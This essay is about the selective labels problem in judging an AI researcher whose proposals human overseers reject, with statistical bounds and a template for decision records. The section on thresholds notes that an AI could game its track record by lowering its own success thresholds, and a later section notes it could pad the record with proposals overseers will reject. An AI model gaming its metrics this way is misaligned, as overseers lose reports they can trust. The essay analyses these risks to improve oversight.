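# Scoring an AI researcher's overruled proposals: the selective labels problem

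## Why nobody learns whether a rejected proposal would have worked

The selective labels problem arises in judging decisions from past data when the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Statisticians first met the problem in courts, banks and hospitals, and it now occurs in AI research too. An AI researcher here is an AI system that proposes research directions and usually runs the experiments. Its overseers are the people who approve, change or reject its proposals.

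Suppose an AI researcher working with a team that trains language models proposes removing near-duplicate documents from the training data. It predicts that a small model trained on the cleaned data will gain at least two percentage points on a fixed mathematics test. Before any work starts, the team adopts that threshold as the criterion for success. The overseer doubts the idea. She has one week of computing time to allocate, and she uses it to test a new learning-rate schedule (a plan for how fast the model adjusts during training) instead. The new schedule gains one point.

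The team now knows how well the schedule works. It knows no more about the duplicates than it did a week earlier, because nobody trained a model on the cleaned data and there is no test score to compare with the threshold. The duplicates idea is an overruled proposal, meaning one that the AI researcher recommended and an overseer rejected or replaced with another direction. Anyone who later tries to score the AI researcher's judgement will have no result for this proposal.

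### Courts, lenders and clinics

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome of a case. For a research proposal, the label is whether the work met a success criterion fixed in advance. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its current name and illustrated it mainly with bail. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, that decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, as *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains. Courts can check the prediction only for the defendants they release, by seeing whether they return for their hearing.

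This matters because many courts now consult software that makes the same prediction. More than 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use such risk assessment tools, according to a survey by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Courts need to know whether the software predicts better than judges, but outcomes are available only for defendants whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of everyone arrested. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a method that addresses this problem by using differences between lenient and strict judges.

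Lending has the same structure, but with a second step after approval. A lender sees whether an applicant defaults only if it approves the loan and the applicant then accepts the terms, as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) note in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. Research also has a second step, because a team can give too little computing time to a project its overseer approved and then drop it, so the project never gets a label. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) adds the example of hiring, where an employer never sees the job performance of a candidate it turned away.

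The term "selective labels" is recent, but the problem is older. Medical statisticians have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to examine further. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trace this work to papers from 1978 and 1983. Economists call the problem endogenous sample selection.

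### Four combinations of advice and decision

A little notation makes the gap exact. For each proposal $i$, let

- $A_i = 1$ if the AI researcher recommends running it, and $0$ if it advises against;
- $D_i = 1$ if the overseer has it run, and $0$ if the overseer rejects it;
- $Y_i^* = 1$ if the proposal would meet its success criterion when run, and $0$ if it would not.

The label $Y_i$ that ends up in the record is then

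$$Y_i = \begin{cases} Y_i^* & \text{if } D_i = 1 \\ \text{missing} & \text{if } D_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) uses this form for bail decisions, with "not observed" in the second line. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy write the relation more compactly as $Y_i = D_i \times Y_i^*$. The product is convenient in algebra, but it equals zero for every rejected proposal, which is also the value for a project that ran and failed. A table that keeps $Y_i$ but drops $D_i$ therefore records unknown results as failures.

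To write $Y_i^*$, we must assume that the outcome depends only on whether the proposal runs, and not on who made the decision or what happened to other proposals. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) states this condition for decisions in general. Research can violate it, since a team may work half-heartedly on an idea that was forced on it, and one project's success can make the next one easy. The assumption is reasonable for separate, short experiments with a fixed budget, and without something like it, the question "would it have worked?" has no definite answer.

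The AI researcher's advice and the overseer's decision combine in four ways.

| | Overseer has it run ($D=1$) | Overseer rejects it ($D=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI researcher recommends it ($A=1$)** | Agreement. Outcome seen. | Disagreement: an overruled proposal. Outcome missing. |
| **AI researcher advises against it ($A=0$)** | Disagreement: an ignored objection. Outcome seen. | Agreement. Outcome missing. |

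Agreements help little in comparing the AI researcher's judgement with the overseer's, because both made the same call. Disagreements are more informative, but only one kind produces results. Suppose a colleague wants to double the batch size and the AI researcher predicts no benefit. If the team goes ahead anyway, the run shows who was right. But if the AI researcher wants to remove duplicates and the overseer says no, no run takes place. The only disagreements with known results are therefore those where the AI researcher objected to someone else's proposal.

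A lab can learn from its ordinary records whether an AI researcher is right to be more cautious than its overseers, but not whether it is right to be bolder. Two AI researchers could have identical recorded outcomes even if every overruled proposal of the first would have succeeded and every overruled proposal of the second would have failed.

D'Amour ran into this asymmetry as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers decided on applications, and the company wanted to know whether a machine learning system could improve on their decisions. The company could easily check the system's default predictions for applicants whom the system would have refused but the officers had approved, because it had their repayment data. It couldn't check the predictions for applicants whom the system would have approved but the officers had refused,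 because there were no repayments to observe. The commercial question concerned this second group, since the company had to weigh wider access to credit against its own solvency.

How much does the missing cell matter? D'Amour discusses a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives an exact answer, and it carries over to research proposals with little change. Let a failed project cost one unit and let a missed success cost $c$ units. Now compare two policies: always following the AI researcher, and always following the overseer. Where they agree, they cost the same. Where the AI researcher objected and the project ran anyway, the outcome is on file and the difference is known. That leaves the overruled proposals. If such a proposal would have failed, following the AI researcher would have cost one unit more. If it would have succeeded, following the AI researcher would have saved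 $c$ units. Each overruled proposal thus leaves a range of $1 + c$, and over the whole record the range of possible differences between the two policies has width

$$(1 + c) \times \Pr(A = 1, D = 0).$$

The second factor is the share of all proposals that overseers overruled. Sample size does not appear in the formula, so if overseers keep overruling the AI researcher at the same rate and nobody runs the rejected work, five years of records leave the comparison as uncertain as one year does.

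### What the overseer knew and did not write down

The team could estimate a rejected proposal's chance of success from the success rate of similar approved proposals. If the team approved ten other data-cleaning projects and six met their criteria, perhaps the duplicates idea had a 60% chance.

The repair works if the record contains everything that influenced the overseer and also bears on success, but the record is rarely that complete. Unobservables are information that influenced the decision but that nobody recorded. The overseer in the example may remember a similar attempt that failed at her last job, she may have noticed a bug in the proposed cleaning script, or she may just find data work dull. The first two reasons make failure more likely and the third has no bearing on it, but the log records all three only as "rejected".

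Using the success rate of similar approved projects to score rejected proposals can overrate or underrate the AI researcher, depending on why overseers rejected them. If overseers mostly relied on private knowledge that predicts failure, the rejected proposals are worse than the approved ones they resemble on paper, so the rate is too high. It is too low if overseers were mostly prejudiced against unfamiliar ideas that would have worked. Nobody can tell from the data which error occurred, because both the overseers' reasons and the outcomes are missing for the rejected proposals.

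Overseers may also care about things other than success. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point about judges, who may weigh racial inequities or the risk of violent crime in particular, while an algorithm scores a single outcome. A research overseer can reject a proposal she expects to succeed because it costs too much or creates a security hazard, so it would be wrong to score her rejection as a prediction of failure.

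A recent medical study measured how badly inference across this gap can go. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models learned to predict which of these patients would then need a stent or bypass. Among examined patients, they scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing, at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days. Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, since untested patients have no catheterization result and the study had to use later events instead.

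The study's simulation has no such complication, and its settings show how selective testing can mislead a model. Some simulated patients have a disease that does not show on the ECG. A separate warning sign, visible to the doctor but missing from the model's data, appears in 90% of these patients and in 10% of the others. Under the most selective policy, doctors test patients with the most reassuring ECGs at a rate of 90% if they have the warning sign and 5% if they don't. Within this group, doctors therefore test 81.5% of the patients with the hidden disease and 13.5% of the rest. The odds of hidden disease are about six times the whole group's odds among tested patients, and about a fifth of the whole group's odds among untested patients. Doctors test 90% of patients with the most alarming ECGs whatever their other signs, so testing does not shift the odds for them. A model trained only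 on tested patients learns that a reassuring ECG carries extra risk, which is false for the untested patients.

In research, an unpromising write-up corresponds to the reassuring ECG, and the overseer's unrecorded reason for optimism corresponds to the warning sign. Overseers approve proposals with unpromising write-ups when they have such a reason, so the success rate of those proposals is a poor guide to how the ones the same overseers rejected would have done.

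### The overseers' record is hidden too

An overruled proposal isn't necessarily an error by the AI researcher, because the overseer also lacks evidence of how the project would have turned out. If she approves a project that fails, she finds out, because there is a bill for computing time and a disappointing result linked to her. But she gets no correction when she rejects a project that would have succeeded, so she can go on rejecting good work for years without anyone, including her, noticing.

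*Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (Ouss and Stevenson, 2022) describes this imbalance among the magistrates who set bail. After a man released on a $1,000 bond drove into a Wisconsin parade and killed six people, the court reassigned the commissioner who had set the bond. Nobody can point to a comparable case of excessive harshness, because nobody observes what a detained person would have done if free. Officials who are penalized only for leniency will tend to be too harsh.

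In February 2018 the Philadelphia district attorney's office stopped asking for cash bail for a list of lower-level offences. The share of defendants whom magistrates released without any financial or supervisory conditions rose by 11 percentage points, and Ouss and Stevenson found no detectable increase in missed court dates or new crime. Magistrates had apparently been imposing conditions that achieved nothing, and had no reason in their own records to stop. The reform did not change how many people stayed in jail, so the finding applies to conditions of release, not to detention. Research oversight is only analogous to bail, and a lab that rewards bold bets might make its overseers too lenient rather than too strict. Still, a long list of rejections is not evidence that the rejections were right.

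### Who sets the agenda in 2026

The problem matters because AI systems now do much more than carry out instructions, though people mostly still choose the direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour (an agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own). Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes a safety project in which agents designed every experiment themselves. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed about 23% of it. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

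The broadest evidence comes from a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It covered agents inside four frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Practice may have changed since the assessment, which dates from February and March, but OpenAI's account from September describes the same division of labour.

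That division creates overruled proposals, and it also makes a track record useful. Anthropic says its own staff earn freedom in stages. New employees carry out tasks that someone else specified, experienced ones receive a goal and choose their own method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. An AI researcher could earn freedom the same way if its managers could see how its judgement had turned out.

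When Anthropic tried to measure that judgement, it knew how the human researchers' steps had turned out but had only a model's opinion of the steps the AI suggested. Its staff picked 129 moments at which a human researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the human or the AI had the better next step. The best model available in April 2026 won 64% of these comparisons. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human's move had been strong, the AI suggestions won only about 20%.

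Researchers can avoid missing outcomes when experiments are small enough to try every proposal. Kanke had six models propose 415 small experiments and then had other AI agents attempt all of them, including those that the proposing model ranked last. Each attempt had at most 45 minutes on a single graphics processor. Kanke could then check the models' priorities directly. Their first choice matched the experiment that a panel of AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. A lab cannot try every proposal in a full-scale training run, so some outcomes stay unknown even when no human chooses which proposals to run. Kanke cites an automated system that tries out its hypotheses in pilot experiments and runs only the best-supported ones in full, so its expectations about the others are never tested at full scale.

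A lab considering whether to give an AI researcher its own budget needs the missing outcomes most, because the AI researcher would use that budget to start some projects that its overseers would have refused. The most direct evidence the lab could have is how earlier projects of that kind would have turned out, and its ordinary records contain none of it.

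## Recording proposals, decisions and success criteria before results are known

A lab can sometimes recover a missing outcome long after the decision, by running the rejected experiment or estimating its result, but it needs a record made at the time to know what the AI researcher predicted and why the overseer said no. An overseer who rejected a proposal to remove duplicates, and later hears that this worked elsewhere, may sincerely believe she always found the idea promising. If the proposal was vague enough, almost any result can pass for the predicted one.

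Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models' estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in the model, prompt, questions, treatment of outliers and other choices. Results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported the effect, its absence or its reverse by choosing which version to publish. Someone who tests a vaguely worded proposal a year after it was rejected has much the same freedom, and probably already has an opinion about who was right.

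Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. The template covers exact model versions, the main outcome, the rule for interpreting it, the grounds for excluding data, and how many variants the researchers tried beforehand. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a similar practice to automated research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where they had AI agents freeze a write-up of each method before seeing any result. But preregistration is for experiments that someone intends to run, so a rejected proposal also needs a record of the decision.

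### What the record contains

The proposal to remove near-duplicate documents could have left a record like this one, with invented numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal as submitted | Remove near-duplicate documents from the training data and train the small model on the rest. Full text and cleaning script attached, version 1. |
| AI researcher's advice and forecast | Run it. 70% chance of meeting the criterion. |
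| Success criterion | Average gain of at least 2.0 percentage points over the current small model on the fixed mathematics test, across three training runs. A run that crashes gets one repeat. |
| Earlier tests of the idea | None by this team. |
| Cost | One week of computing time. |
| Overseer's forecast | 25% chance of meeting the criterion. |
| Decision | Redirection. |
| Reason | Doubt that it works. A similar attempt at the overseer's last job gave no gain. |
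| What runs instead | New learning-rate schedule, with the same model, test and computing time. Criterion: a gain of at least 1.0 point. Overseer's forecast: 60%. |
| Result of what ran | Gain of 1.0 point (entered later). |
| Result of this proposal | Missing. |

The team fills in every row except the last two before any work starts. It keeps the proposal's original text because a summary written after the rejection will tend to make the idea look worse. It also records the reason for the rejection, which was a failed attempt at the overseer's last job. That attempt was an unobservable in the bare log, but now anyone who estimates this proposal's chances from similar approved projects can take it into account.

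The two forecasts show how much the AI researcher and the overseer disagreed, which the decision alone does not. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, $(p - Y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability, $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower scores are better. If someone eventually runs the experiment and it succeeds, the AI researcher scores 0.09 and the overseer 0.56. If it fails, they score 0.49 and 0.06. The overseer should write down her forecast before she sees the AI researcher's, or the two will influence each other.

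The funder Open Philanthropy kept forecasts of this kind for its grants. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) explains that staff who recommend a grant can enter a prediction, a confidence and a date, and later mark the prediction true or false. The 743 predictions scored this way had an average Brier score of 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But predictions entered the database only after the funder had approved the grant, so if a rejected applicant found money elsewhere and succeeded, there was no forecast to compare with the result. The person who made a prediction also usually scored it, which makes generous readings of ambiguous outcomes more likely. A lab can avoid both problems by logging forecasts when the AI researcher submits the proposal and having a third party enter the results.

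American mortgage lenders keep a record that is closer in some ways to what a lab needs. Under the disclosure rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, non-exempt lenders must record what they did with each application and the principal reasons for any denial. They must also record the result from any automated underwriting system (software that assesses credit risk). An analyst can therefore find the applications that the software favoured but the lender denied, which are the counterpart of overruled proposals. The rule also separates denials from applications that the applicant withdrew or never completed, a distinction that a research log loses if it marks them all "closed".

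### Kinds of overruling and reasons for it

When a proposal is simply refused, nothing identifiable takes its place, but when the decision redirects resources to another project, as in the sample record, that project's result is known.

Modified proposals are the easiest to score wrongly. Suppose the overseer lets the team remove exact copies but not near-duplicates, and the test score rises by half a point. That result is the label for the overseer's version. Recording it under the AI researcher's proposal would blame the AI researcher for the failure of an experiment it didn't propose. If the overseer's version had succeeded, the credit might belong to her change. The record should have separate entries for the original proposal, with its label missing, and the modified version, with its own label.

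A postponed proposal may still get a label. But a postponement without a date is a refusal in practice, so the team should set a date after which the proposal counts as refused. It should also save the model the proposal was meant to improve, because six months later the team's current model may be better and a two-point gain over it much harder to achieve.

The reason for a decision is separate from the kind of decision. An overseer may doubt that the idea works, think it costs too much, fear that it could do harm, or want something else done first. Only the first reason is a disagreement about whether the idea will succeed, because an overseer who rejects an idea for its cost may well expect it to work.

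People don't always give their real reasons, and "too expensive" is easier to tell a colleague than "I don't believe it". The overseer's forecast is a useful check on her stated reason. If she cites cost but puts the chance of success at 20%, she also doubts the idea.

The reason for a rejection doesn't affect the AI researcher's true success rate, which covers every proposal, but it matters when a lab compares the AI researcher's judgement with the overseer's. That comparison should use both parties' forecasts or, if those are missing, only the proposals rejected because the overseer doubted they would work. The lab should count rejections for possible harm separately, because it can't responsibly run a dangerous experiment just to complete its statistics.

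### Working and beating the alternative

People who say that an overseer was wrong to reject a proposal may mean that the proposal would have succeeded, or that it would have produced a larger gain than the project that ran instead. Let $G_i$ be the gain the rejected proposal would have produced, $t_i$ its success threshold, and $G_j$ the gain from the project that ran. The first claim is $G_i \geq t_i$ and the second is $G_i > G_j$.

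A proposal can miss its own success criterion and still be better than the work chosen instead, or meet the criterion and be worse. The learning-rate schedule gained one point. If removing duplicates, as the AI researcher proposed, would have gained 1.5 points, the proposal would have missed its criterion but still been the better use of the week. If the schedule had instead gained three points and removing duplicates would have gained 2.5, the proposal would have met its criterion, but the overseer would still have been right to spend the week on the schedule.

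The label $Y_i^*$ answers only the first question. That is enough to check the AI researcher's forecasts, but a lab deciding whether to hand over a budget cares more about the second, because money spent on one project is not available for another. Answering the second question also requires a record of both projects with the same starting model, test and cost. If the alternative had a different aim, such as faster training, the gains can't be compared unless the team agreed on a common scale beforehand. Teams should record the measured gain as well as the yes or no, because two successes alone don't show which gain was larger.

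### rTaste, a study that attempted every proposal

The most complete record of this sort comes from rTaste, Kanke's study of 415 small experiments, though nobody overruled any proposals in it. Six models started from seven language processing papers from August and September 2026, which were recent enough that few follow-up studies existed to copy. Each model worked on each paper once as a single researcher and once as a team of several instances, and proposed five small experiments each time. One provider refused the requests in one of the 84 combinations, which left 83 sets of five.

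The order of the steps makes the record useful. A model first committed to five registrations. Each contained a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, a method detailed enough for a stranger to follow, and a registered event, meaning a statistic that had to pass a stated threshold. After committing, the model gave the probability of each event and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Another AI agent, which saw neither the forecasts nor the ranking, then implemented each experiment. Kanke deleted that agent's results, reran its code on a fresh machine, and used only the new number to determine whether the event had occurred. The rerun produced a number for 412 of the 415 experiments.

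Three AI auditors then judged whether each experiment had followed its registration, whether its evidence was valid and how valuable it was. They found 369 sound, meaning both faithful and valid. To test the auditors, Kanke had another model plant a defect in copies of ten experiments. The auditors' majority vote caught eight and raised no false alarm on the ten originals. But pairs of auditors agreed poorly on whether an experiment was faithful to its registration, with kappa scores between 0.09 and 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Auditors also judged 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 to be unsound, against 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A proposal's label therefore depends partly on who implements the experiment and who audits it, so a lab should record both.

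The models' forecasts were informative, with a Brier score of 0.192, against 0.240 for a baseline that gave every experiment the event rate found on the other six papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the registrations, forecast about as well, so the proposing model gained no measurable advantage from having searched the literature and having access to the paper's code. This is encouraging for record-keeping because it suggests that a full written proposal contains most of the AI researcher's information about the proposal's chances. As Kanke notes, the design may explain part of this result, since each registration had to be complete enough for a separate agent to implement.

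The rankings were less impressive. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but the models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and rank them roughly in that order. Taking the first experiment each model wrote down would have done almost as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). First choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

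In rTaste, the registered event occurred for 47% of the models' first choices and 29% of their last choices. A lab that ran only its AI researcher's favourite ideas would therefore tend to see a higher success rate than if it ran the whole list, even if its overseers had no judgement of their own. However, the models in rTaste had been told that every experiment would run, and they might rank differently when the ranking decides which experiments are run.

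### How the threshold moves the success rate

The registered events occurred in 25% of the sound experiments by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and in 52% of those by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who read these as success rates would conclude that the second pair was twice as good at choosing experiments.

Much of the gap probably comes from how each model defined success. In 122 of their 140 experiments, the first pair required one end of a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, to pass the threshold. The second pair did so in 5 of 135 and mostly required only that the measured value pass. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 points and removing duplicates gains 2.4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The run succeeds if only the measured value has to pass, but fails if the lower end of the 95% interval has to pass, because that is $2.4 - 1.96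 \times 0.5 \approx 1.4$.

Across all six models, events with a plain threshold occurred in 45% of sound experiments, and events with a confidence bound occurred in 22%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stricter test, because nearly all the events with a confidence bound came from two models. Those models also proposed more experiments that went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of, and such experiments passed less often.

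A cleaner case from the study involves four sets of proposals that tested whether a model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Three reviewers, also AI models, read all four results as support for the idea. Three required a gap of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth required 8 and fell short, so a track record would have counted it as a failure.

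An AI researcher that sets its own success thresholds can therefore improve its apparent track record by lowering them. The team can prevent this by applying one rule to all proposals of a kind, or by having someone other than the AI researcher set the threshold. It should also record the measured effect and its interval, so that a later reader can rescore all the proposals under a common rule. Even then, success in this sense only partly indicates whether an experiment was informative. Among sound experiments, reviewers found the evidence informative in half of those whose success event did not occur, usually as evidence against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in a fifth of those whose success event did occur.

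### When nobody can state a criterion

Recording success criteria in advance assumes that a test exists. Some proposals have none, such as an attempt to clarify what it means for an AI system to have a goal, or to judge whether a collection of safety tests gives a reason to trust the system. Experiments and further predictions can expose a mistake in empirical research, but in conceptual research people can only think about the answer and argue over it. The distinction depends on how an answer can be checked, so relativity isn't conceptual research in this sense. It was a great conceptual advance, but observation and mathematics could test it.

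The problem is acute in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that errors in this field can go undetected even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful AI system in situations where it could do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, and must judge how much the results imply about its behaviour in those situations. The paper calls such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

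Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems with the same training may also repeat one another's mistakes, so ten papers that seem to confirm a conclusion may provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences later work would reveal the error, but here a lab might release a dangerous system before that happens.

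This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it applies less to the large share of safety research that produces ordinary experimental results. But Bowkis and colleagues list choosing between research directions as a hard-to-supervise task. If they are right, an overseer's opinion that a rejected conceptual proposal would have failed is weak evidence that it would have.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals and estimated how often they would agree on which of two was better. Agreement was 53% at first, barely above chance. It was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing their disagreements, and 77% on a final set of 92 pairs, which kept only confident preferences with a clear gap in scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose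 because somebody had misread the proposal. The AI researcher and the overseer have already disagreed about any overruled proposal, so agreement on these proposals is probably below 77%.

Errors in such labels shrink the measured difference between AI researchers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose reviewers label proposals as successes or failures, each label is right with probability $a$, and reviewers make their errors independently. Two reviewers then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so 68% agreement means $a = 0.8$. If one AI researcher's true success rate is 70% and another's is 50%, their labeled success rates will average 62% and 50%, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 12. With 53% agreement, the gap shrinks to about 5 points, and a lab would need a great many proposals to detect it.

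Assuming that reviewers err independently is optimistic, because reviewers who share a mistaken theory will make the same errors. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee accurate labels. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research that other people completed after the systems' training data ends, so that the answers are known but the systems can't have seen them. This can show how good an AI researcher's judgement is on comparable questions, but it doesn't label the proposal that the overseer rejected.

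A team can also use an opinion as a success criterion. Open Philanthropy once forecast a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. This forecast is definite enough to score, but its label records only what the expert thought. A lab that uses such labels should mark them as opinions and exclude them from the success rate it calculates from measured results.

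## What the record shows if rejected proposals are ignored or counted as failures

Even a team that logs every proposal, forecast and decision has no results for the proposals it rejected. The two simplest ways to compute a success rate from such a log are to leave those proposals out or to count them as failures.

Suppose an AI researcher recommends 200 proposals in a year. Overseers approve 120 and reject 80. Of the approved proposals, 72 meet their success criteria. If the team had also run the rejected proposals, 24 of them would have succeeded, but no one involved knows this.

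| | Proposals | Successes if run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Rejected | 80 | 24 (unknown to the lab) | 30% (unknown to the lab) |
| All | 200 | 96 (unknown to the lab) | 48% (unknown to the lab) |

The AI researcher's true success rate is 96/200, or 48%. These overseers have some skill, because the proposals they approve succeed twice as often as the ones they reject would.

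### Ignoring the rejections

If the lab leaves out the rejected proposals, it gets 72/120, or 60%, which is 12 points too high. This is the easiest score to produce by accident, since a spreadsheet skips empty cells when it averages a column.

The 60% would be correct if rejected proposals would have succeeded as often as approved ones. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when whether they are hidden doesn't depend on what they would have been. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, where chance decides who receives which treatment. An overseer is supposed to choose better than chance would. Filling in each missing outcome with the average for approved proposals doesn't help, because it relies on the same assumption. It adds 48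 assumed successes to the 72 real ones, which gives 120/200, or 60% again.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let $r$ be the share of proposals that overseers reject, $p_1$ the success rate of approved proposals, and $p_0$ the success rate that rejected proposals would have had. The true success rate is $(1-r)p_1 + r p_0$, so ignoring rejections gives a score that is off by

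$$p_1 - \left[(1-r)p_1 + r p_0\right] = r(p_1 - p_0).$$

In the example this is $0.4 \times (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.12$. The lab knows $r$ and $p_1$ but has not measured $p_0$.

### Counting the rejections as failures

If the lab counts all 80 rejections as failures, it gets 72/200, or 36%, which is 12 points too low. The shortfall is $r p_0$, the share of all proposals that overseers rejected but that would have worked (here 24/200), so this score can never be too high.

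Some published measures work similarly to this rule, though few people would defend it openly. Anthropic tracks how often its coding agent succeeds in sessions with staff, and counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The measure is fair when an engineer rightly corrects the agent. But a session may also count as a failure when an engineer steers the agent away from an approach that would have worked, so some of the rise could come from engineers interfering less.

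The benchmark by Baig and colleagues measures how often a model picks the research proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for human experts. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a model can predict researchers' preferences, which was the aim. But nobody ran the proposals, so the 60% doesn't measure how often the model's choices would have succeeded. A model that correctly favoured an idea the researcher disliked would be marked wrong.

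Averaging the two scores gives the correct answer only when rejected proposals would have succeeded exactly half as often as approved ones. The numbers in the example happen to meet this condition, so the truth lies halfway between 36% and 60%.

Both scores also depend on how strict the overseers are. Suppose a stricter group had judged the same 200 proposals and approved only 60, of which 42 succeeded. Ignoring rejections would give a score of 70%, and counting them as failures would give 21%, though the AI researcher's true success rate would still be 48%. A lab that compared this year's score with last year's could easily mistake a change in how strict its overseers are for a change in the quality of its AI researcher's proposals.

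The choice of score matters even more if a lab uses it to train or select AI researchers. Suppose the AI researcher adds 100 hopeless proposals and overseers reject every one. Its true success rate drops to 96/300, or 32%, but the score that ignores rejections stays at 60%, because bad ideas don't lower it if overseers reject them. Counting rejections as failures would penalize the hopeless proposals, but also any good ideas that overseers reject. An AI researcher rewarded on that score would do best by proposing what its overseers already believe.

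### The range that the record supports

A lab can also leave the missing outcomes open and work out which success rates remain possible. Manski has developed this approach since 1989, and for a yes-or-no outcome it takes one line of probability. The success rate over all proposals is a weighted average of the rates for approved and rejected ones:

$$\Pr(Y^*=1) = \Pr(Y^*=1 \mid D=1)\Pr(D=1) + \Pr(Y^*=1 \mid D=0)\Pr(D=0).$$

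The log supplies every term except $\Pr(Y^*=1 \mid D=0)$, the success rate that rejected proposals would have had. Calling that unknown rate $q$ and putting in the numbers from the example gives

$$\Pr(Y^*=1) = 0.6 \times 0.6 + q \times 0.4 = 0.36 + 0.4q.$$

If every rejected proposal would have failed ($q = 0$), the true success rate is 36%. If every one would have worked ($q = 1$), it is 76%. These worst-case bounds are 0.4 apart, which is the share of proposals that overseers rejected, because each of the 80 unknown results can change the rate by 1/200. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that such bounds are called "worst case" because they rest on no assumptions and so give the widest range consistent with the data.

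A longer record doesn't narrow the range. With 2,000 proposals and the same proportions, the bounds are still 36% and 76%. The sampling error around the 60% shrinks from about 9 points either way to about 3, so the lab would be more confident in a number that is still 12 points too high.

The range narrows only when fewer outcomes are missing. Each rejected proposal that the lab later runs narrows it by half a percentage point, regardless of which proposal it is or whether it succeeds. AI researchers may widen the range, because they can produce ideas much faster than a lab can test them. Anthropic reports that working with its models has already generated far more ideas and projects than it has the capacity to pursue. If the AI researcher in the example had made 1,000 proposals and the lab had still run only 120, with 72 successes, the bounds would be 7% and 95%.

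Ranges this wide have discouraged statisticians before. Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954, but Cochran later decided that the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect are often of little practical interest because they often include zero. But Manski argues that researchers should accept a wide range when the data and credible assumptions support nothing narrower.

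How useful the range is to a lab depends on the decision the lab faces. Suppose the lab will give an AI researcher its own budget only if at least a third of the researcher's proposals would work. The AI researcher in the example passes, because even the lower bound is 36%. If the requirement is 80%, it fails. If the requirement is 50%, the lab can't tell from the record whether it passes, although a report that gave only the 60% figure would suggest that it does.

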